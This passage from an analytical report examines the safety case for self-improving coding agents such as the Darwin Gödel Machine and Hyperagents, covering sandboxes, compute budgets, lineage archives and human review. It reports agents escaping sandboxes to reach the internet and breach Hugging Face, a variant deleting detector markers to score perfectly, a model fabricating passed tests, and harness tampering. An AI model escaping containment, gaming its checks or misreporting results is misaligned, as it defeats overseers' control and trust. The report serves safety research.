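The reply also fits some of the three incidents better than others. Anthropic's was a plain misconfiguration. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software that the company had meant to leave available, and Anthropic distinguishes its own case from OpenAI's on these grounds. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. An unknown flaw is not an operator's mistake. It may go unused for years if the programs inside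 the sandbox never look for it, but an agent that keeps searching when it is stuck can find it and use it to escape. The security of a sandbox therefore depends partly on what runs inside it, and a container that was adequate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not be adequate for a newer model.

The July incident also shows that agents can sometimes affect limits outside their own code. The service for installing software was outside the agents' code, but they could send it requests and leave files on it. Putting a limit outside an agent protects the limit only if nothing the agent is allowed to do can alter or misuse it. For a self-improving agent, this condition applies to the relay for model calls, the archive, and the program that reads the results.

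The people in charge often did not know that containment had failed. Some OpenAI staff had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and they had the service rebuilt and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Much of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis, but only of the events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI admitted its role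 five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Uneventful runs are weak evidence that a sandbox is closed, because an opening can go unused for thousands of runs before a model uses it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and only six led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. Zhang and colleagues' account of how they monitored the DGM does not mention checking network traffic, where an unexpected connection would be easiest to see. The published logs of *Hyperagents* are better evidence because they include every tool call, so someone who looked for an agent's attempts to reach outside the sandbox could find them.

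For the DGM's own runs, the premise remains plausible. The model was much weaker, the tasks gave it little reason to attack anything, and nobody has reported an escape. For a new run with a 2026 model, it is not enough to say that the run is sandboxed. A reasonable minimum is to take the precautions Anthropic listed as missed, which are checking every path to the internet before the tests begin and watching the logs while they run. OpenAI's September incident shows that the automatic shutdown needs testing too, because an agent can do a great deal after an alert while people decide whether to stop it. The DGM's strict time limit on each execution at least stops the agent without anyone having to notice a problem.

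## How limits on compute and scope reduce the risk

The second premise of the DGM's safety case is that a narrow task and limits on time, rounds and spending restrict what any run can do. These limits work even when nobody is watching. A small budget reduces the number of variants the loop generates, so it has fewer chances to produce a dangerous one. It also rules out training a new foundation model, so the agents can only make better use of an existing one. The run ends at a set round, whether or not the agents are still improving.

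### What a run costs

The main DGM run on SWE-bench produced one new agent in each of its 80 rounds and took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues put its cost at about $22,000, or $275 per variant. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $350, so the tests alone would have cost $28,000 if every variant had attempted all 60. The loop saves money by dropping the variants that fail the first ten tasks.

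The two simplified versions of the system, one without self-improvement and one without the archive, cost about $10,000 each. The full system probably cost more partly because better agents tend to be more expensive to run than the starting agent, although Zhang and colleagues found that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. To that extent, a fixed budget pays for fewer variants as the agents improve.

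A team's budget is still a poor guide to how many variants it can produce. On Polyglot, with the o3-mini model, 60 tasks cost about $5, a seventieth of the SWE-bench price. At that price, a team could test 4,400 agents for $22,000, not counting the cost of writing their edits. The DGM experiment on made-up tool calls ran nearly twice as long as the main run, but it tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, which would have cost less than $20 per agent at the same SWE-bench price per task.

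### More variants, more chances

Suppose that each proposed change has a probability p of some unwanted property, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n proposals has it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The middle row of the table uses 0.42%, the rate at which GPT-4 proposed avoiding the sandbox in the STOP experiment. The other two rates are invented for comparison.

| Probability per proposal | At least one in 80 proposals | At least one in 1,000 proposals |
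|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.42% | 29% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 98% | over 99.9% |

This illustration doesn't estimate the risk of any real run, but it shows that a small budget helps most against faults that are neither common nor very rare. A common fault will probably appear within 80 rounds, and a very rare one probably won't appear even in 1,000, so the length of the run matters less for those.

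A proposal can cause harm only if the parent implements it, the new code runs, and the effect gets through the sandbox to something that matters. If one in a hundred such proposals led to harm, another invented figure, the chance of harm at the 0.42% rate would be about 0.3% over 80 proposals and 4% over 1,000.

The assumption of independence is wrong for these systems because children inherit their parents' code. A single bad edit early in a run can end up in dozens of later variants, so a few faulty proposals may produce many faulty agents.

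A short run also doesn't help much against a fault that is easy to reach. The variant that disabled the researchers' detector for made-up tool calls was number 114 in the archive, but it was only two edits away from the starting agent. If the numbers follow the order of creation, an 80-round run would have ended before that variant appeared, but another run could have made the same two edits in its first few rounds.

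### Frozen weights and a single task

The DGM's scope is narrow because the model's weights stay frozen, the only goal is a higher score on coding tasks, and the agents cannot change the outer loop.

The limit on the weights is the firmest, because cheaper computing doesn't weaken it. The weights of Claude and o3-mini are on their developers' servers, where the agents can send text but cannot alter the model. A team that runs an openly available model on its own machines has less protection, because the weights stay frozen only as long as the team chooses to keep them out of the agent's reach. Training a large model from scratch would still be far too expensive for such a team, but adjusting an existing one takes much less computation. Ren and colleagues survey methods that update a model using its own output, feedback on that output, or experience from tasks.

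Restricting the goal to coding limits what the search rewards. An agent that became better at deceiving people, for example, would score no higher unless that skill also helped it pass the tests. But the restriction applies only to the score, so the agent can still write any program. Zhang and colleagues warn that edits made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce security flaws, and that the self-improvement loop could amplify such problems over successive generations if the benchmark does not measure safety.

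Researchers are also widening the range of tasks. *Hyperagents* added paper review, robotics and the grading of mathematical proofs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest running the DGM on many varied tasks to evolve a generalist agent. Each addition may be harmless, but a safety argument that relies on agents doing only programming exercises would no longer cover these agents.

### Cheaper search and cheaper models

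The DGM chooses parents largely by their own scores, which are an imperfect guide to what their descendants will achieve. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues instead judge an agent by the combined benchmark results of its descendants. They borrow the idea from biology, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. They show that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants produced so far.

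Guided by that estimate, the Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using fewer CPU hours. The financial savings may differ, because the DGM's costs came from calls to foundation models.

More efficient search can reduce risk or raise it. If a team stops once it reaches the old score, it needs less search, so there are fewer chances of a bad edit. But researchers competing for the best benchmark result have an obvious reason to spend the same budget as before and get a stronger agent.

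Zhang and colleagues expect better models and cheaper computing to make methods like the DGM more accessible. If the price of the same model calls fell to a tenth, $22,000 would pay for about 800 variants instead of 80. At the illustrative rate of 0.42% per variant, the chance of at least one unwanted proposal would rise from 29% to about 97%. Time would still be a constraint, but a weaker one, since a team can run rounds in parallel. The DGM already ran two at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. Providers also limit how fast a customer can call their models, which was one reason Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini on Polyglot.

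### Improvements that outlast a run

Ending a run stops the agents but does not delete what they have learned to do. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents that had evolved on some tasks could make faster progress on others. They took agents from 100-round runs on paper review and robotics and had them grade solutions to math Olympiad problems.

To choose the agents, they also looked at descendants. For each agent i with at least three descendants, they computed a growth score:

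G(i) = the average, over all descendants j, of (score of j − score of i) × 0.6^d

Here d is the number of generations between i and j. The factor 0.6^d gives less weight to improvements made many edits later, since these depend less on the original agent. In each run, the agent with the highest growth score became the starting point for the new task.

For this test, the researchers kept the meta agent fixed and had it produce 50 new task agents. The transferred agents achieved a median accuracy gain of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the starting agent. Most of the benefit came from the meta agent. Transferring it alone gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

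The contrast is smaller than it looks. The original agent scored zero because it did not give its grades in the required format, so its score is weak evidence of how well it could grade. The transferred agents also began at zero, which the researchers attribute to the change of task. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds, with the meta agent free to change. The agents that began with transferred code reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Transfer seems to help an agent reach a good score sooner without noticeably raising its final score.

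However, a budget limits agents less if they improve sooner. A cap of 50 rounds is much less restrictive when the first agent has already been through a long search elsewhere, so researchers who describe a run as short should also count the rounds that produced its starting agent. An earlier search does not always give this advantage. Agents from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to the earlier tasks gained 0.0 on the grading task, so their runs had produced no general skill at improving agents that could carry over.

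### Letting agents choose the parents

The fixed outer loop keeps decisions about survival and testing away from the agents. An agent that could rewrite the budget, for example, could keep the run going. *Hyperagents* keeps these parts fixed partly for safety and, in the main experiments, also to isolate the effect of letting agents rewrite themselves.

The DGM paper cites the researchers' limited computing budget as a different reason for keeping the loop fixed. Zhang and colleagues thought that evolving the loop as well might take exponentially more computation to reach the same gains. Cheaper computing would remove this reason.

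The preliminary experiment in *Hyperagents* opened one part of the loop. Parents were at first chosen at random, and the newest agent in the archive could then rewrite the selection rule. The evaluator and the number of rounds stayed fixed. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote versions of a well-known formula that balances good scores against neglected options:

priority = score + w × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

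N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number this agent has, and w is the weight of the bonus for neglected agents. In some runs, added code increased w by 40% when scores had almost stopped varying.

| Rule for choosing parents | Median test score, averaged over paper review and robotics (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407 to 0.432) |
| Random at first, editable by the agents | 0.491 (0.387 to 0.512) |
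| Fixed rule written by the researchers | 0.532 (0.384 to 0.586) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents' rules failed to beat the handwritten one because they had become complicated and sensitive to their settings. This is convenient for safety, since on present evidence researchers lose no performance by keeping the rule out of the agents' hands. That may change if a later system chooses parents better than people do. Keeping the fixed rule would then mean worse performance, and switching to the new one would let the agents that wrote it influence which code survives.

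### Can budgets simply stay small?

A defender can reply that people set budgets, so a team that decides on 80 rounds gets 80 rounds however cheap they become. This is right for a single careful team. The loop can enforce the cap without understanding anything about the agents, which makes the cap one of the more dependable safeguards in the case.

The strength of a limit on self-improvement depends on whether the team counts rounds or computation. A round in *Hyperagents* is one opportunity to create an agent, and the computation used in it can vary, up to a time limit. A 100-round run on paper review and robotics used about 84 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, of which 33 million went on self-modification. Some agents used the number of rounds left to plan their edits. One wrote instructions to consider fundamental changes while more than five rounds remained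 and to make only cautious ones at the end. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could run an entire evolutionary search within one round, so it might try hundreds of candidates that the outer loop would count as a single variant. A team that caps rounds therefore also needs to cap model calls and enforce that cap outside the agent's code.

Researchers also have reasons to raise the cap. The DGM paper leaves open whether a longer run would overtake the best commercial agents, and the obvious way to find out is to run one. Longer runs are less tempting for now because progress in *Hyperagents* levelled off within a few hundred rounds. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed set of tasks may be responsible, and they propose larger, changing sets to keep progress going.

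Each team's compute budget limits only its own runs, and the code for both systems is public. If fifty groups each ran 80 rounds, each could truthfully call its experiment small, but together they would produce 4,000 variants. At the illustrative rate of 0.42%, about 17 of those would begin with an unwanted proposal. A small budget is a good reason to think one run is unlikely to go wrong, but a much weaker reason to think the same of many runs across many groups.

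## What a record of every variant can and cannot show

Limits on time and computing make a harmful self-modification less likely. The third premise of the DGM's safety case is that lineage tracking helps researchers respond if one still occurs. The archive records how each variant arose, so researchers can look for the change that caused a fault, go back to an earlier version and study what went wrong.

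### What the archive stores

The DGM's records link each variant to its parent, its test scores and a diff, which lists the lines removed from and added to the parent's code. Zhang and colleagues also promise to publish the prompts, the settings and the agents' full logs. The diff for variant 24 in the main SWE-bench run, for example, shows that the agent replaced a command for overwriting whole files with one for replacing a single passage. The new command returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Many later variants built on this edit.

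Suppose a late variant starts deleting files it should leave alone. A researcher who can test for this fault can find its origin by bisection. She first tests the variant halfway along the lineage. If it has the fault, the cause is in the earlier half of the edits; otherwise it is in the later half. Each test halves the number of edits that could be the cause, so five tests are enough for a lineage of 32 edits. The method assumes that the fault persisted once it appeared and that the test gives the same result every time. Neither is certain for an agent whose model samples its output at random, as the DGM's models did.

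Parent links are less useful when code moves between branches. In *Hyperagents*, an agent can read the whole archive, so it could copy a function from a variant that is not its ancestor. In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (2026) studied how to trace faults among agents that adopt each other's code. They planted a change that let one kind of request skip a confirmation step, then let the agents revise the code and pass it on. When the records of copying were hidden, a method based on bisection identified the right origin in only 42.4% of 158 cases.

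Yu and Cui's method puts each suspect function into the faulty program and checks whether the program still behaves the same way on a range of inputs. When it finds a match, it repeats the search from the agent that function came from, in case that agent had also copied it. The method was right in 96.8% of cases. However, Yu and Cui refined it on the same histories they used to test it, and each fault had a single planted cause, so real faults would probably be harder to trace. Recording every copy when it happens would be simpler.

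Published records also let outsiders audit a run. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an AI model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to look for "harness tampering" in material from several self-improving systems. The term covers edits that make an agent look better without improving it, and edits that break rules on access, accurate records or completeness. The model flagged at least one suspect edit in 63.1% of the DGM's rounds and 73.6% of those in *Hyperagents*.

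Those percentages don't measure proven tampering, because the real edits have no verified labels. Among edits the researchers planted, the same model flagged 74.9% of the bad ones and 6.3% of the matching harmless ones. A real round can contain many harmless edits, and any of them could cause a false alarm. The definition of tampering also doesn't require intent, so a careless mistake can count. The audit therefore doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' report that they found no harmful or malicious behaviour. People would have to check the flagged edits by hand to find out how much tampering there was.

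The archive also omits variants that the DGM discarded for failing its basic checks, and some of those may have failed because of a reckless edit. Measuring how often agents propose dangerous changes therefore requires the logs of the discarded variants too.

### A perfect score after two edits

The archive exposed a fault most clearly in the experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's made-up tool calls. In one log, the model reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them, and explained that a total running time of 0.001 seconds was to be expected. Sakana AI points out that such logs become part of the agent's later input, so the agent then treated the invented results as real.

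To detect when a model only imitated a tool call in plain text, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. A model imitating a call would tend to copy the markers too, so a separate function searched the model's own text for them. The researchers hid this function from the agents during self-modification.

Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks per variant enough because a model that invents tool results on one task is likely to do so on others. A variant could earn up to one point per task for avoiding invented tool calls. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more for using tools in all its calls to the model, so it could not get full marks by giving up tools. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the tasks.

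Variant 96 reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67, which is the average of, for example, two tasks that scored 2 and one that scored 1. Variant 114 got a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers from its log, although it was instructed not to change them. With no markers to copy, the model could invent a tool result without triggering the detector.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, the same kind of fault as STOP's attempts at reward hacking. The diff shows exactly which lines the agent removed, but such an edit can look harmless. The agent replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool's name, input and result, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reader who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it.

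Sakana AI says the traceable lineage let the team catch such behaviour quickly. This supports the third premise, but the conditions were favourable. The lineage was only two edits long, the perfect score was conspicuous, and the people reading the diff had designed the detector. A variant that gained a few points by weakening a check someone else had written would be harder to spot.

The record also didn't prevent the hack. The loop had already given the variant its perfect score before anyone discovered what the agent had done, and Sakana AI acknowledges that preventing such attempts needs more work. Hiding the checking functions from the agents helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see these functions, though they give no rates. But hiding them could not protect the markers, which were still in code the agent could edit.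 A program outside the agent could have recorded the real tool calls instead.

Longer searches may produce more of this. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) studied coding agents that repeatedly optimise a program, such as code for graphics chips. The share of runs in which the score rose without any real gain increased from 26.4% at 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% at 100. Those agents were not rewriting themselves, so the figures don't carry over directly to the DGM, but they suggest that a long lineage of rising scores needs more scrutiny than a short one.

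### Changes that people can trace but not explain

A diff shows what an agent changed, but the effect of the change also depends on how the model responds to the new code. The DGM produced several versions of its finer-grained editing tool, and Zhang and colleagues note that different implementations of the same feature can lead to very different performance. A programmer could understand the code in each version and still not know which one would help the model most.

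*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that successive agents in a lineage cheated less often when writing fast programs for graphics chips. The system had selected agents by a numerical grade on a different kind of task, and that grade never measured cheating. The researchers could not tell which rewrites reduced the cheating, so they also cannot tell which future edit might undo the improvement.

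To find the cause, researchers could remove edits and measure the agent again. This is manageable if each edit works independently. If edits interact, researchers may have to test combinations of them, and a lineage of ten edits has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Many of these would not run, because later edits often rely on code that earlier ones introduced.

A more detailed record would make some of these comparisons easier. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes logging every event, including changes to the agent's own rules. Researchers could then replay a run as it was before a self-modification and see where the agent's behaviour diverged afterwards. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not test it on a self-improving agent. A replay would also need new model calls once the changed code sent the model a different prompt, and the answers could vary by chance.

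Even this would show only when the behaviour changed, not necessarily why. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret. A complete lineage would link such an agent to its ancestors, but tracing it might not help people understand the agent, even if they had time to read every change.

### Old scores under new rules

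An archive can also hold a safe program while the system keeps choosing an unsafe one. A separate team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), demonstrated this with parts of the DGM in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They evolved programs that must check permission before acting, using the DGM's unmodified functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores. They ran the same tasks with OpenEvolve, an open-source system that also improves code through repeated edits.

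The editing models had to make the programs use fewer resources without breaking any rules. A full permission check used 12 units, while checking whether a permission's version number had changed used one. A program could therefore save units by storing the result of a full check and reusing it until the version number changed. Programs that did this could pass all the initial tests.

After eight rounds, the researchers changed the rules. In one version of the experiment, a permission also depended on a grant higher up, much as an employee's access may depend on their manager's. In the other, it also depended on how the organisation currently classified a resource. Either condition could change without changing the version number that the program checked, so a program could keep acting on a permission that no longer applied.

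The system still ranked its programs by their old scores. In 22 of 48 histories, it kept an unsafe program in first place although the archive contained a correct one. Those 22 programs were still in first place after 100 rounds. In one history that used the DGM's functions, the system kept selecting a program from round 3 with a stored score of 0.108. Its score under the new rules was zero, and the archive already contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13.

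The researchers then retested every stored program under the new rules to update the scores. In that history, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the editing model had written any new code. The table compares the two approaches after 60 rounds. Both sets of tests cover the new rules, but the independent tests combine events in ways the original tests did not. A program can be safe without being fully correct, because a fully correct program also has to complete the work it is permitted to do.

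| Scores used for selection | Unsafe on original tests | Fully correct on original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored before the rule change | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed after the rule change | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The three remaining failures came from gaps in the original tests. One program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old decision for request B look current. Refreshing scores could not reveal this fault because none of the tests covered that sequence.

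All 22 failures on the original tests occurred with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, and none with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the problem did arise with Sonnet in a further experiment on Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules, where 12 of 24 histories ended unsafe under the old scores. The original tests therefore don't show that Sonnet is generally safer. The outcome seems to depend on which shortcuts a model writes for a given task and whether a later rule change makes them unsafe.

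The DGM's benchmarks did not change during a run, so its stored scores did not become outdated in this way. But a score is evidence only about the conditions under which the agent was tested. If people give an old variant a newer model, or use it where permissions can change, they need to test it again.

The choice of which programs to retest also matters. In another set of 72 histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared checking the program the editor revises, called the parent, with checking the program the system runs. By coincidence, 22 of these histories also ended unsafe when the system used only old results. Checking only the parents left all 22 unsafe. Checking only the programs the system was about to run reduced the number of unsafe endings to zero on the original tests and two on the independent ones, even though some parents were still unsafe.

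### When every new version fails

Current tests can detect an unsafe program without stopping it. For example, a system might keep one program in use while a model writes possible replacements. In each round, the system tests the current program and two new versions, then selects one that passes. Untested code can't take over under this rule, but if all three programs fail, the system keeps using the current one despite its failure.

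To isolate this problem, Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave each of 42 faulty programs to both GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 for repair. In 14 cases, six with GPT and eight with Sonnet, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. Restoring the original, correct program made all 14 safe, while keeping the current program left them all unsafe, with the same proposals and test results.

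The failure can last for many rounds if the editing model is bad at writing repairs. In a longer follow-up, 346 rounds ended with an unsafe program still in use, although the system's tests had rejected that program and both alternatives every time. All but one of these rounds used Qwen3 Coder, the weakest of the three editors at this task. A better editor would shorten the failure, but the system would still need a safe rule to follow until a repair is ready.

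The study tests three remedies that work together. Current validation requires a program to pass tests of the current rules before the system runs it. Validated rollback returns the system to an earlier version that passes those tests now. If no earlier version passes, the system pauses until it has a working repair.

Rollback without new tests would have been a poor substitute. In each of the 72 histories, it would have restored the latest program that had passed every old test before the rules changed. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 were wrong in some other way, so almost half were faulty.

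Sometimes no stored version is good enough. In 24 histories, a further rule change invalidated every program in the archive, including the original. The editor needed one round of repair in 23 of these histories and two in the other. During that extra round, a system that kept the current program ran unsafe code, while one that paused did not. However, pausing also stops permitted work.

The remedies still allowed useful improvement. The main study ran 288 histories of 12 rounds for each method. When the editor always revised the current program for efficiency and tests were limited at first, running costs fell by 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were fully correct. With validated rollback, running costs fell by 43.5% and all 288 were correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which was greater than the savings if each version handled only one batch of work. With 100 batches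 per version, the total cost including tests was about 65% of the original program's.

An old version can also help with repairs even if the system doesn't run it. Three other editing models, including Qwen3 Coder, worked on the 42 faulty programs for six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had revised the faulty code, compared with one when they had started from the original correct program. Most of this difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger editors did well from either starting point.

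These results come from artificial tasks in which people had specified exactly what the program was allowed to do. Each history began with a correct program, and the researchers assumed that their tests were accurate. A general coding agent has no such complete list of permitted actions. The study also used only a few of the DGM's functions and kept the editing model and its procedure fixed. In another experiment, which simulated customer service for airlines and shops, the agents did not clearly propose more unauthorised actions as they evolved. The study shows that an archive can preserve a known fault, but not how often this happens in ordinary DGM runs.

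### What a rollback has to reach

Finding a faulty variant doesn't remove its influence from later rounds. The DGM's selection formula gives every variant in its archive some chance of becoming a parent, except one with a perfect score. A variant with no children has a selection weight of about 0.0067 if it solves no tasks and 0.5 if it solves half. A fault that inflates a variant's score is more likely to spread, because raising the score from 40% to 60% would almost triple the variant's weight. Unless somebody removes a faulty variant from the pool of possible parents, the loop may build on it again.

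Deleting a faulty variant does not remove the fault from descendants that have already inherited its code. If there are 25 of them, each one needs testing, because some may have lost the fault through later edits. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that people should judge a rollback by all the affected descendants they have found, not just by the first faulty item reported. It also recommends isolating a faulty component and recording its lineage before deleting it, since deletion could destroy the evidence of how the fault arose.

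Restoring old code may also leave other effects of a change in place. An edited agent might have saved notes, changed the format of a data file or passed information to another agent before its code was restored. *EvoUndo* (2026) points out that testing whether a modification improves an agent doesn't show that people can undo its lasting effects.

Memory is harder to repair than code, even when people can read every word. If an agent saves a false test result and later includes it in a summary, deleting the original entry leaves the false claim in the summary. The agent may not use that claim until a much later task requires it, so the effect of a note is harder to judge than the effect of a change to a command. Memory can also make an agent behave less safely without any edit to its code.

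Changes to a model's weights are even harder to inspect, because comparing the old and new numbers does not show what the model learned. If developers have merged several rounds of training into one model, it may be difficult to remove the effect of just one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore treats a rollback as partial unless the restored system, any surviving stored data or added weights, and the agents that depend on the system all pass new tests.

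## How much human review can catch

The fourth premise of the DGM's safety case is that people inspect the recorded changes and have found nothing harmful. This is good evidence only if those people would probably have noticed a fault.

### Approving changes and reading them later

"Human oversight" can refer to several procedures, which protect against different things.

| Kind of review | What people read | What it can prevent | What gets past it |
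|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Every change, before the new code runs or before the variant can become a parent | A fault that the reader recognises never enters the lineage | Faults that the reader does not recognise |
| Sampling | Some of the changes, chosen at random or by risk | Faults common enough to turn up in the sample | A single bad change outside the sample |
| Review afterwards | Changes, scores and logs that the loop has already used | Further use of a faulty variant | Whatever happened before somebody looked |
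| Review on exit | Only the code that people take out of the experiment | Harm to users of the finished agent | Damage during the run |

The DGM runs relied on reviewing changes afterwards, and nobody approved them in advance. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say they maintained human oversight throughout, but their safety discussion does not mention anyone approving individual changes.

In a 2024 statement, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, endorse this requirement and add that approval is meaningless if the person who gives it does not understand the work. The DGM meets the 2024 requirement only on a loose reading, in which approving a run counts as approving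 all 80 changes in it.

Zhang and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether human oversight should become a goal that the system optimises, perhaps through people's ratings or through models that judge on people's behalf. One risk is that if a variant's score included reviewers' approval, the search would favour code that reviewers like, including code they are wrong about.

### Six variants a day

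The main DGM run produced 80 variants in about two weeks, or just under six a day. One person can read that many code changes. The change that created variant 24, for instance, rewrote parts of one tool and added a 65-line file of tests. If each change takes half an hour to read, a day's output takes about three hours.

The researchers could even have approved changes in advance. A new variant appeared about every four hours, day and night, so a reviewer working office hours would have slowed the run but not stopped it. Only about 41 of the 80 variants could still edit code and so enter the archive of possible parents. A reviewer who approved variants just before they entered it would have had about three to read each day. Rejected code would still have run once, but inside the sandbox and under a time limit.

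Reading the logs is a much bigger job. If 41 variants each attempted 60 tasks and the other 39 stopped after ten, the run generated 2,850 task logs, or about 200 a day, not counting the extra tests for the best agents. Nobody can read that many carefully, and some faults, such as Claude's made-up tool calls, appear in the logs but not in any code change.

Zhang and colleagues do not say in their safety discussion how many changes or logs a person read. The arithmetic therefore shows only that one person could have read all the code.

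Having a person read every variant also stops working after a modest increase in scale. The *Hyperagents* experiments on paper review and robotics used five runs of 100 rounds, which produce 500 variants. A person who reads six a day would need about 83 days to finish. Single steps can also be quick. In one set of notes that Zhang and colleagues include, a hyperagent recorded at 1:03 that its paper-review results had become worse, and at 1:06 that it had corrected the prompt.

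Suppose a reviewer can read R changes a day and notices a fault in a change she reads with probability c. If the agents produce G changes a day, and G is larger than R, the share of faults she catches is

share caught = c × R / G

With c = 0.8 and time for 12 changes a day, she would catch 80% of the faults at the DGM's pace, because she could read every change. At 60 changes a day, she would catch 16%. These figures are invented, and they assume she keeps reading as carefully. Under pressure, she might instead skim all 60 and be less likely to notice a fault in any one of them.

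### Review at a company that doubled its output

One software company shows how people respond to that pressure. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI tools to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes per engineer that were merged, or accepted into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

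The average active developer went from proposing 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
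| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

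Quality did not visibly collapse. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of all changes. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the following two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't conclude that the lighter review worked as well as the old one. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the review that controls merging has become more lenient, and the other measures miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, the models may have written better code, or faults may have gone unnoticed, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

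Reverts are a particularly poor guide to the faults that matter in self-improving agents, because people only revert faults they notice. They notice a crash, but an edit that weakens a check, as variant 114's did, makes the results look better, so nobody has a reason to undo it.

Reviewers still engaged with the AI-written changes they had time for, but they had time for a smaller share of the total. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

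Reviewers of public software projects may also be paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. People commented on specific lines in only 3% to 7% of changes from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the accounts most like a self-improving loop. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged changes by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention because cleaner code would also attract fewer of them, and Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention.

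### How often reviewers notice a fault

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires code with known faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. Other bugs violated only the conventions of a particular field. For example, one function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had passed its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although passing either limit should have been enough. Across four models from three families, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was.

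Five functions are too few to establish a general rate, but the same contrast is plausible for human readers. For example, a reader had to know the purpose of the log markers to object to variant 114.

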